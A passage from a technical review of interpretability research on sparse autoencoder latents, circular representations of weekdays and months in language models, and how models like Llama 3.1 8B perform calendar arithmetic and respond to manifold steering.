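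| Person is an actor | 0.830 | well-known actors and film figures |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | strings of numbers |

The number of latents needed varies widely between concepts. "Living room" looks like a unit-level concept, while a headline's date seems to have no latent of its own. The latent for men actually fires on women, so a classifier can treat its inactivity as evidence of men.

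When Kantamneni and colleagues increased *k* from 1 to 512, AUC rose on almost every task, usually gradually but sometimes with a jump. SAEs with a higher L0 did better, while dictionary size hardly mattered. SAE classifiers still rarely beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. When the researchers used validation scores to choose between SAE classifiers and five standard methods, they chose the SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and using it there slightly lowered the average test score. The rise in AUC with *k* within the same SAE is the result relevant to whether detecting a concept takes one latent or many.

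### Why extra latents help

Absorption would produce such a rise, because latents for particular words fill the general latent's gaps. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found that the latents that took over from a letter's main latent were mostly for single words or stems. Each covered about 1% of the tokens the main latent missed, and together they covered between 50% and 71%. A classifier that added these latents one by one would improve slowly over dozens of steps, so its curve would look like that of a distributed concept. The gaps shrank as L0 increased, with the probability that the general latent fires when the specific one does rising from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99.

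The label may also combine several concepts. Presidents, senators and revolutionaries are all politicians, and if an SAE had a good latent for each, detecting "politician" would take all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a classifier on picking out politicians among historical figures. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and then dropped the least relevant. This made the classifier more robust to altered inputs on two other tasks but not on this one, and they infer that this task needs all eight. The result does not show whether the eight latents divide up the politicians or encode each one jointly. Other labels require two properties at once. Zhang and colleagues found no single latent for tokens that begin with both a space and a capital letter, and the best match was the overlap of two latents.

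Some labels are wrong. One of the 113 tasks used a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a classifier with 128 latents, which matched it more often than a classifier on the raw activations. The larger classifiers had probably learned some of the labeling errors. An improvement with *k* can therefore come from fitting errors in the labels rather than from detecting the concept better.

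Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on photographs that included no tench, a kind of fish, and combinations of the learned latents still detected tench to some extent. Training could not have produced a joint code for a class missing from the data, so the detection came from latents for other things that happened to overlap in a useful way.

To establish a population code, a study would have to show that the latents' relative strengths carry information. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced each activation with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't. The classifiers got worse, so the strengths matter. But a strong activation may only mean that one latent matches the input better, which is compatible with a unit-level concept. Neither study establishes a population code for any yes-or-no concept.

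High scores from a single latent deserve the same suspicion. One latent had an AUC between 0.988 and 0.991 on three different news topics. It cannot represent all three, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to the length of the texts. Another latent fired mainly on punctuation, but it seemed to recognize text written by ChatGPT because the machine-written examples more often ended in a period. The "living room" latent represents something closer to the English words than to the room. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped from 0.99 to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

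### From a latent back to a concept

Researchers usually start with a latent and look for a label. Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well this works for SAEs trained on three image models. They cut each picture into 16 patches and had a captioning model describe every patch. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a latent. It proposed a concept, then used that concept to predict the latent's activations on the patches of ten other pictures. Each latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

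As a check, they had people do the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. The language model scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the 16 participants whose answers they kept averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 pictures, the model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement is positive but its strength is uncertain.

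The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, explaining between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their latents were hard to predict. Average caption-based scores ran from 0.15 to 0.35 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, from 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK SAEs, and from 0.28 to 0.43 for SAEs that pick latents one at a time (matching pursuit). Sparser codes were not reliably easier to interpret. About half of the latents were active on a typical patch in the L1 SAEs and a fifth in the TopK SAEs, yet the TopK latents scored lower. The scores did not correlate strongly with other common measures of interpretability. One of these, a rating of how similar a unit's activating pictures are, was higher for the units of one raw image model than for the SAE's latents, while the caption-based score was lower.

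This is only indirect evidence about whether the code is sparse or distributed. Chiaburu and colleagues mention that debate as background from neuroscience, but they scored latents individually and did not compare them with groups of latents. A latent that carried one part of a joint code would probably score low because no short description would fit it. A good latent for a texture would probably score low too if the captions left that texture out.

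### Steering with one latent

Adding one latent's decoder direction can be enough to make a model write about a concept. Anthropic did this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. This result doesn't show that the latent fires whenever the bridge comes up, or that the model normally relies on that direction alone. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, so a latent that works well for steering may be poor at detecting the concept.

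*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Peng and colleagues summarize, is the largest comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. For each concept, *AxBench* took the latent that best predicted it and increased its activation while the model answered an unrelated question, such as where to go today. Another model judged whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and finetuning the model both worked better than increasing the latent's activation.

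That result weakens the case for steering with SAEs, but it is little evidence about how the concept is encoded. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, such as a request to include a concept. The latent that best predicts a concept may also be the wrong one to raise, and they cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs steer well when the right latents are selected. A fair test of whether a concept is distributed across latents would compare changing one latent with changing several from the same SAE, keeping the size of the change equal, and measure whether the group produces more of the concept with fewer side effects.

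Removing a concept is harder than adding it, because other latents may have absorbed the concept and still represent it. If removing one latent fails to erase a concept, that is therefore poor evidence for a population code.

### Discovery instead of action

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that SAEs were tested on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher chooses the concept beforehand, and many other methods can then find or add it. SAEs, they argue, are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already know. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. They used the labels as hypotheses, and more of these were statistically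 significant than hypotheses from topic models or from prompting a language model directly.

Discovery requires less of a latent than detection does. If a latent's label suggests that surprise attracts readers, researchers can test the idea by marking every headline for surprise themselves, without the latent. The test would still work if the latent had missed a third of the surprising headlines, though such a latent would be an unreliable detector. Latents used for discovery therefore need to be specific enough to suggest the right idea, but they don't need the sensitivity that a unit-level concept requires.

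Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others may consider known concepts the more important problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after the negative results. Discovery is also limited where codes are joint, because a list of labeled latents has no entry for something that only a combination expresses. Another example from Peng and colleagues comes close to this. When a language model added 36 and 59, one active latent stood for a last digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50. Neither stands for 95, so a researcher has to combine them to see the answer.

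## Whether models hold weekdays and months on circles and compute with them

The concepts in those tests were either present or absent, which leaves little for several latents to represent jointly. The day of the week has seven values in a repeating order, which a model could store by placing the days on a circle. Engels and colleagues searched for such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first needed a rule for telling one two-dimensional concept from two separate concepts that happen to appear together.

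### When two dimensions form one concept

Every point on a circle has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so a skeptic could describe any circle as two ordinary one-dimensional concepts. Engels and colleagues answer with a statistical definition. A feature, in their sense, is a function that assigns a short vector to each input in some subset, for example to each mention of a weekday. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its vectors divides their entries into two groups, $a$ and $b$, whose joint distribution has at least one of these forms:

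$$\text{separable: } p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)\qquad\quad \text{mixture: } p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

In a separable feature, $a$ and $b$ are independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. In a mixture, the inputs fall into two sets that do not overlap. One set contains a share $w$ of the inputs, and $b$ is always zero on it ($\delta$ puts all the probability at zero). A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

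A one-hot code has one entry per possible value, and it represents a value by setting that value's entry to 1 and all the others to 0. A one-hot code for dog breeds could have hundreds of dimensions, yet it is reducible because it is a mixture. The poodle entry is zero for every other breed, and all the other entries are zero for poodles. "Poodle" is therefore a one-dimensional concept that never occurs together with another breed, so it can be split off from the rest. Every other breed can be split off in the same way.

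Noise in real activations means that neither condition ever holds exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)\qquad\quad M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\;P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ under any rotation, where mutual information is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. A value near zero means that the feature is close to separable. To compute the mixture index $M_\epsilon$, Engels and colleagues project the feature onto a direction $v$, add a constant $c$ and measure how often the result is smaller in magnitude than $\epsilon$ times its typical size, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. The index is the highest share that any choice of $v$ and $c$ gives, and a large share suggests a mixture.

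Suppose a model stores seven equally common days. With a one-hot code, the entry for Monday is zero on six days out of seven, so the mixture index is 6/7, or 86%. If the days instead sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line passes through at most two corners and the tolerance is too narrow to include a third, so the index is 2/7, or 29%. The heptagon's separability index is about 1.95 bits, a large part of the 2.81 bits needed to name a day, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other considerably. By both measures, the heptagon looks like one two-dimensional concept.

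The definition has some odd consequences. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square are separable, since a rotation turns the two coordinates into independent coin flips. Under a strict reading, the heptagon of weekdays is also reducible. It counts as a mixture because two of its seven points lie exactly on a line. It is irreducible only under the graded indices, or if a model also fills the arcs between the days. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered one based on interventions but preferred a rule that does not depend on a chosen set of prompts.

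### Searching a dictionary for circles

The search starts from an SAE's dictionary rather than a list of concepts. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from covering a plane with only two decoder directions, because both latents would have to fire together. The SAE should instead learn many directions in the plane, and neighboring ones will be similar. Decoder directions for unrelated concepts should be nearly perpendicular.

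They therefore clustered the decoder directions by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents from a public SAE on layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 8, linked each decoder direction to its two nearest neighbors and removed links with a similarity below 0.5. The groups that remained connected formed roughly 2,700 clusters.

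Next, they ran the SAE on many activations and set every latent outside one cluster to zero. This left only that cluster's contribution to the reconstruction, and inputs on which none of its latents fired were dropped. They then projected these partial reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, starting with the first and second, and looked for shapes. They could also apply the two indices to each plane and average the scores. On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

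In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Among the 1,000 clusters, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, when sorted by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. Combining the two indices differently put the months at 105th, so the automatic ranking is a rough guide. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

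The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly reflected the strength of the concept, which also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembles a cone. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled such reconstructions to equal length and plotted them in three dimensions in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. The loops for days and months in Mistral 7B bent up and down through the third dimension, a bend that the flat plots had hidden. The years formed an open curve, as expected, since years do not repeat.

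These three concepts are few given that Engels and colleagues examined about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B. In Mistral, they found no other clearly irreducible feature. They do not know whether models have few such features or their method misses most of them. Grouping latents by similar direction can miss those that fire together but point in different directions. An alternative is to group latents by co-activation.

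A circle in such a plot is evidence of how the model arranges the days, but not of how the days are divided among the latents. Seven latents that each fire on one day would produce the same circle as a larger set with overlapping responses, if their decoder directions were spaced around a circle. Engels and colleagues also found circles in the raw activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the name of a day or month, so the SAE did not create them. These circles appeared in the top two principal components at many layers.

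### Changing the day in the middle of a sum

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues needed a task in which the order of the days matters. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". With seven starting days and gaps of one to seven days, there were 49 weekday prompts. Twelve months and gaps of one to twelve gave 144 month prompts. The models answered this many correctly:

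| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct weekday answers and 12 correct month answers. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the sums, so a model can have a circle without benefiting from it on this task. Of Mistral 7B's 19 wrong month answers, 17 were one month too early. The two larger models did poorly on the same problems when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

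The intervention changes the starting day inside the model while leaving the prompt alone. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations at the day's token to their top five principal components. They then fitted a linear probe $P$ that maps these five numbers as closely as possible to the day's position on a circle,

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha)=\big[\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big]$$

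where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. For months, 12 replaces 7. To substitute another day $\alpha'$, they built the activation

$$x^{*}=\bar{x}+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')-P\,W\bar{x}\big)$$

Here $W$ projects an activation onto the five components, $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the probe and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts (the notation is slightly tidied). In the plane of the circle, the new activation has the new day's position, and in every other direction it has the average value. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the substitute is Friday, the model should answer Sunday.

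They scored each run by the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) minus the logit of the answer that the substitution should produce. They compared the intervention with three controls: copying the five principal components from a run with the other day, copying the entire activation from that run, and replacing the entire activation with the average. Copying the entire activation sets an upper limit on the effect of a change at that position.

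In the early layers of both models, changing only the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation and usually better than copying the five components, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared after about layer 15, by which point the model had copied the day to the last token of the prompt. For Mistral 7B on weekdays, the average difference at layer 8 was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer.

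The plane from the SAE search worked nearly as well, and a probe in that plane gave −2.01 at layer 8. When Engels and colleagues used this probe two layers earlier without refitting it, it gave −2.32. The ordinary probe from layer 8 gave 0.029 there, so the model did not favor the new answer. A cluster of latents thus identified a plane that the model uses, and did so more robustly than a probe fitted to the task.

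Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points at 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's normal radius. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits their view that the angle encodes the starting day.

These experiments establish that the two dimensions are enough to convey to later layers which day the prompt named. They do not establish whether those layers compute the answer by rotating along the circle or in some other way. The answer is also represented on a circle. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues subtracted everything they could attribute separately to the starting day and to the gap, and the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. However, the calculation could produce that circle without using it.

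### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models above. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with gaps of up to two full cycles, and also gave it ordinary additions of numbers up to 100. The pattern of errors already counts against rotation. On a circle, "four months after November" is no harder than "four months after January", because both are turns of 120 degrees. The model treated them very differently:

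| Task | Answer within the starting cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Larger gaps explain some of the difference, since they run past the end of the cycle more often. But accuracy was still lower when the sum passed the end only once, at 68% for months, 88% for weekdays and 81% for hours.

To find where the model combines the day and the gap, they used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, along which a piece of information can be exchanged between prompts. If $h_o$ is the activation in the original prompt and $h_c$ the one in another prompt, the exchange is

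$$h=h_o+R\,(R^{\top}h_c-R^{\top}h_o)$$

If the directions hold the starting month, then copying the activations along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. The share of copies that produce the expected month shows whether the starting month is available at that layer and token.

At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18, exchanging either the starting value or the gap succeeded more than 95% of the time on the three cyclic tasks. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer in which individual neurons process each token position separately.) Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while exchanging the answer almost always succeeded. The MLP had evidently combined the starting value and the gap.

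Yet Feucht and colleagues found no calendar circle at that point, using probes of the kind that Engels and colleagues had used. They found the circle for the starting value at its own token across the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

After layer 18, the model represents the result as an ordinary number. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The evidence is that when Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Exchanges of this type worked at least 40% of the time on each cyclic task, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

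The reverse exchange, copying from month questions into additions, is more informative because it can separate sums that lead to the same month. On a circle of 12, 9 and 21 are the same point, September, so if the model calculated on that circle, nothing copied from the calculation could distinguish them. But when Feucht and colleagues tried this, the model gave different numbers for the two sums. It produced the predicted sum in over 60% of examples, counting those where it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. For questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the exchange still produced the right sum 63% of the time. Many of its calendar errors therefore arise when it converts a correct sum into a month.

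### Circles of numbers, and neurons that share them

The addition mechanism uses circles of numbers rather than circles of weekdays or months. Earlier studies had found that language models represent a number $n$ by its position on several circles at once, with angle $2\pi n/T$ on the circle of period $T$. Feucht and colleagues found the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than the 7-day week or the 12-month year. For example, the number 14 is at 144 degrees on the circle of period 10, 288 degrees on that of period 5 and 252 degrees on that of period 20. The circle of period 2 has only two positions, odd and even. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researchers took part in the study, describes a general addition module that works on "circular representations of numbers".

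To test whether these circles affect the model's answers, they fitted probes on ordinary additions and used them to change the sum in calendar questions. In "four months after March", the sum is 7, because March is 3. Moving the activation to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June, and the model's probabilities shifted to the intended answers on all the tasks. However, they had to push the activation to ten times its usual radius, which suggests that other information in the activation also affects the answer.

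Only 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its total, perform most of the addition. When Feucht and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy on additions fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. All the neurons that matter for months and weekdays are among the 28, so the model uses the same neurons for calendars and arithmetic.

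The neurons in a group represent the result jointly. Each adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and the sum is a vector that points to the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the group with period 10 produces a vector that points to 2, the last digit of 22. This closely resembles the population vector of the motor cortex and is a population code in the strict sense, but its units are the model's own neurons, not SAE latents. Combining groups with different periods makes the result more precise. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

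The finding is consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token and in early layers, before the model had copied it to the end of the prompt. A model could convert the starting day's position on the circle into a number and add the gap to it. Neither group tested this conversion directly, and Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model turns the sum back into a day or month. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forward.

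Llama 3.1 8B therefore represents the days on a circle but does not add by moving around it. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites this result as a reason to separate the shape of a representation from its use, and then asks whether the points between the days have any meaning. No one has traced the addition in Mistral 7B in this much detail, so rotation remains possible there, but the evidence shows only that the circle encodes the starting day.

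### Why text alone can produce a circle

If models do not need the circle for sums, something else has to explain why it appears so regularly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, find an explanation in how often words occur near each other. They start with simple word embedding models, which give every word one vector and learn only from such counts. In these models, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates

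$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. A score of zero means that the words meet as often as chance predicts.

In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mostly on the time between them. March and April are about as closely associated as September and October. A small made-up example shows why this produces a circle. Let the score be 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce every score exactly:

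| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

The first entry is the same for all four seasons. The other two place them in order at equal intervals around a circle, although the example involves no calendar or arithmetic.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. If the scores depend only on distance along a cycle, the table of scores is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Sines and cosines always diagonalize such a matrix. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle of word $i$ on the cycle. Apart from a constant part and an overall scale, its vector is then

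$$\big(a_1\cos\theta_i,\ a_1\sin\theta_i,\ a_2\cos 2\theta_i,\ a_2\sin 2\theta_i,\ \dots\big)$$

The association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ shrink steadily. The first pair of entries therefore dominates, and a plot of the two main components shows a circle. The later pairs bend the circle into further dimensions, much as Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B. The theory covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also closely matched the internal activations of large language models.

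Karkada and colleagues removed every entry that paired one month with another from the scores for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the correct order (the researchers left out May, whose name has other uses). The order survives because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If there are many seasonal words, the 144 missing entries are too few to change the main directions.

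We should therefore expect a circle in a model that has learned which words go together, whether or not it can compute with the order of the months. GPT-2 is one such model. A search for circles in activations will find structure that comes from the text, so interventions are needed to show that the model uses it. Later layers can still use a circle that arises from text statistics, and in the early-layer experiments they did.

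Modell and colleagues derive loops from assumptions about distance instead of word counts. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year, where the distance between two days is the shortest gap around the calendar. They assume a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and directions in activation space. The directions must then have the same topology as the concept, so a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop, though not necessarily a circle. They prove that if cosine similarity also falls as nearby values move apart, distance *along* the loop is proportional to distance in the concept.

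Whether a model meets the proof's assumptions has to be tested with data. For dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the loop correlated with calendar distance at 0.97. Modell and colleagues had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components first, and the remaining components also had structure that calendar distance did not explain. For years in GPT-2, plain differences between years fitted poorly, but a logarithmic scale that gives more room to recent years fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99.

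They also suggest why a model might gain from a loop that bends out of a flat plane. A linear reading of a flat circle can only be a single smooth wave, highest at one point and lowest at the opposite point. If the loop extends into more dimensions, linear readings can take more complicated shapes, such as one with peaks in both spring and autumn. A network's layers rely heavily on linear operations, so such a loop would let them compute more functions of the date directly. This benefit is plausible, but Modell and colleagues did not test whether models use the bends this way.

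### Whether a flat circle is "linear"

The title of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, reflects a dispute over terminology. An earlier version of the paper set off a debate about whether a circle in a plane violates the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues say the debate led to agreement on separating two claims. They reject the claim that every concept is one-dimensional and keep the claim that an activation is a sum of a few concepts.

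In their version of the hypothesis, the activation for a text $t$ is

$$x(t)=\sum_i V_i\,f_i(t)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is an irreducible feature with a few entries and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so models would not have to give up superposition to make room for circles.

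A flat circle is linear in the sense Olah prefers, because its points lie in a plane and add to the rest of the activation like any other vector. But it is not linear in the sense that a concept has one direction and its strength is the distance along it, because "Monday" and "Thursday" differ in angle, not strength. Engels and colleagues accept both descriptions and say their title uses the second sense.

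A code that does not combine by addition would be a more radical departure. Feucht and colleagues mention "onion" representations, which Csordás and others reported in recurrent networks in 2024. In these, the information is carried by a vector's magnitude rather than its direction. Nothing found so far about weekdays or months requires such a code.

The choice of word doesn't affect what an SAE can reconstruct. Decoder directions that span a plane can add up to any point on a flat circle, and the skeptic's two coordinates would also describe the circle completely. But each coordinate alone can't distinguish some pairs of days, and together they behave like one variable. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's single activation can't encode both the angle and the strength of the concept, so the SAE has to represent the position on the circle by which latents fire and how strongly.

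## Whether the weekday circle is continuous or seven separate states

Activations for the weekdays gather at seven places, and the circle is a curve that researchers draw through them. If the model also uses the arcs between the days, an SAE has to encode a continuously varying position, but if it uses only the seven places, seven latents could be enough. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues test the assumption that points all along the curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept, which they call the continuous manifold assumption.

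For weekdays, this assumption requires that some inputs produce activations on the arcs between days, and that an activation there affect later layers in a way that fits a value between the two days. A point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might represent midnight, for example, or mean that the text leaves open which of the two days it is. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a model might respond smoothly to activations that no text produces.

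Some research tools already depend on the assumption that the weekday circle is continuous. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for locating concepts that have many values, such as animals, countries and days. It tests a fitted weekday curve by inserting random points from along its whole length into the model and checking whether the resulting text is about days. Nearly all of those points lie between two days. A model that treated each point as the nearest day would still do well on this test, so a good score is not evidence that the arcs between days mean anything.

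### The evidence for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues saw no points between neighboring days in their plots, so they tried to produce some. They gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined "very early" or "very late" with each day of the week. They projected the activations from layer 30 onto the two main components of the activations for the seven day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

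This satisfies part of the first condition, because ordinary phrases moved the activations in the expected direction. However, the researchers only plotted the activations and did not test whether the model uses the shift. Their interventions at 100 angles around the circle don't settle this either, because they recorded only the model's top answer, which has to switch abruptly somewhere between two days whether or not the representation is continuous.

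Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured the whole distribution of answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven centroids. They then joined the centroids with a cubic spline, a smooth curve through all seven. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days, with one extra category for all other tokens.

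They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order. In a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes moved to words that are not days at all. To compare the two methods, they measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. The distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ was

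$$D(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is zero when they are identical. The total distance along the path was 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for straight lines. The comparison slightly favored the curve, because steering along it changed only 64 components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from the outputs. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 (1 would be a perfect match). The search began from a straight line, so the match to the curve did not come from the starting point.

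These interventions show that following the curve is a better way to steer between days, but they are weaker evidence that the arcs between days have a meaning of their own. The curve of "normal" outputs is a spline through seven averages, so its points between days are interpolated rather than observed model outputs. The reported correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves has the same limitation, since any points between the days came from the fitted splines. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the activations as "seven clusters in a circle".

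### Steering early instead of late

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 on the last token, where the activation represents the answer the model is about to give rather than the day named in the question. Few layers remain after this layer, so a gradual change in the activation can pass almost directly into the output.

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, and let the later layers process the change. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They avoided questions about days because the model has to answer those with one of seven words, which could make any representation look discrete. Where they read the output, the seven weekday tokens had a combined probability of 2%, compared with 74% at the answer position in the earlier questions.

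They built the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues had, with a closed cubic spline $\sigma(u)$ through the seven centroids, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 around the week. For a sentence with activation $a$ that names day $s$, the steered activation is

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid of that day. This replaces the day but keeps whatever else is in the activation. At $u=s/7$, with the days numbered from 0, nothing changes, and at the position of another day the formula adds the difference between the two centroids.

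Moving around the curve in equal steps changed the output slowly near each day and quickly in between, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change. The residual stream also changed in steps, and the contrast between slow and fast changes grew from layer to layer. The steps therefore arose inside the network, although the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, could also produce a staircase from a steady change in the logits.

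They confirmed this with the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the day named in the question at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one. Steering at the named day produced the correct answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no success until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. The two groups therefore do not contradict each other, because one studied the circle of the input day and the other studied the circle of the answer.

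### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. Narrow boundaries, where small changes have a large effect, separate the plateaus. If the arcs are a normal part of the representation, they should be about as insensitive to small changes as the days are.

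The measure is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the layer-28 activation changes with each entry of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity to changes in every direction. They computed it on a grid of points inside, on and outside the curve,

$$p(u,r)=\mu+r\,\big(\sigma(u)-\mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the center and $r$ is the distance from it, with $r=1$ on the curve. The grid had 56 positions around the circle and 17 distances from 0 to 1.6.

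The map had seven minima, one at each day. Beyond the curve, the regions of low sensitivity continued outward from the days, like the spokes of a wheel. The size of the effect depended strongly on the model and on the direction of the small change. These ratios compare sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
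| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

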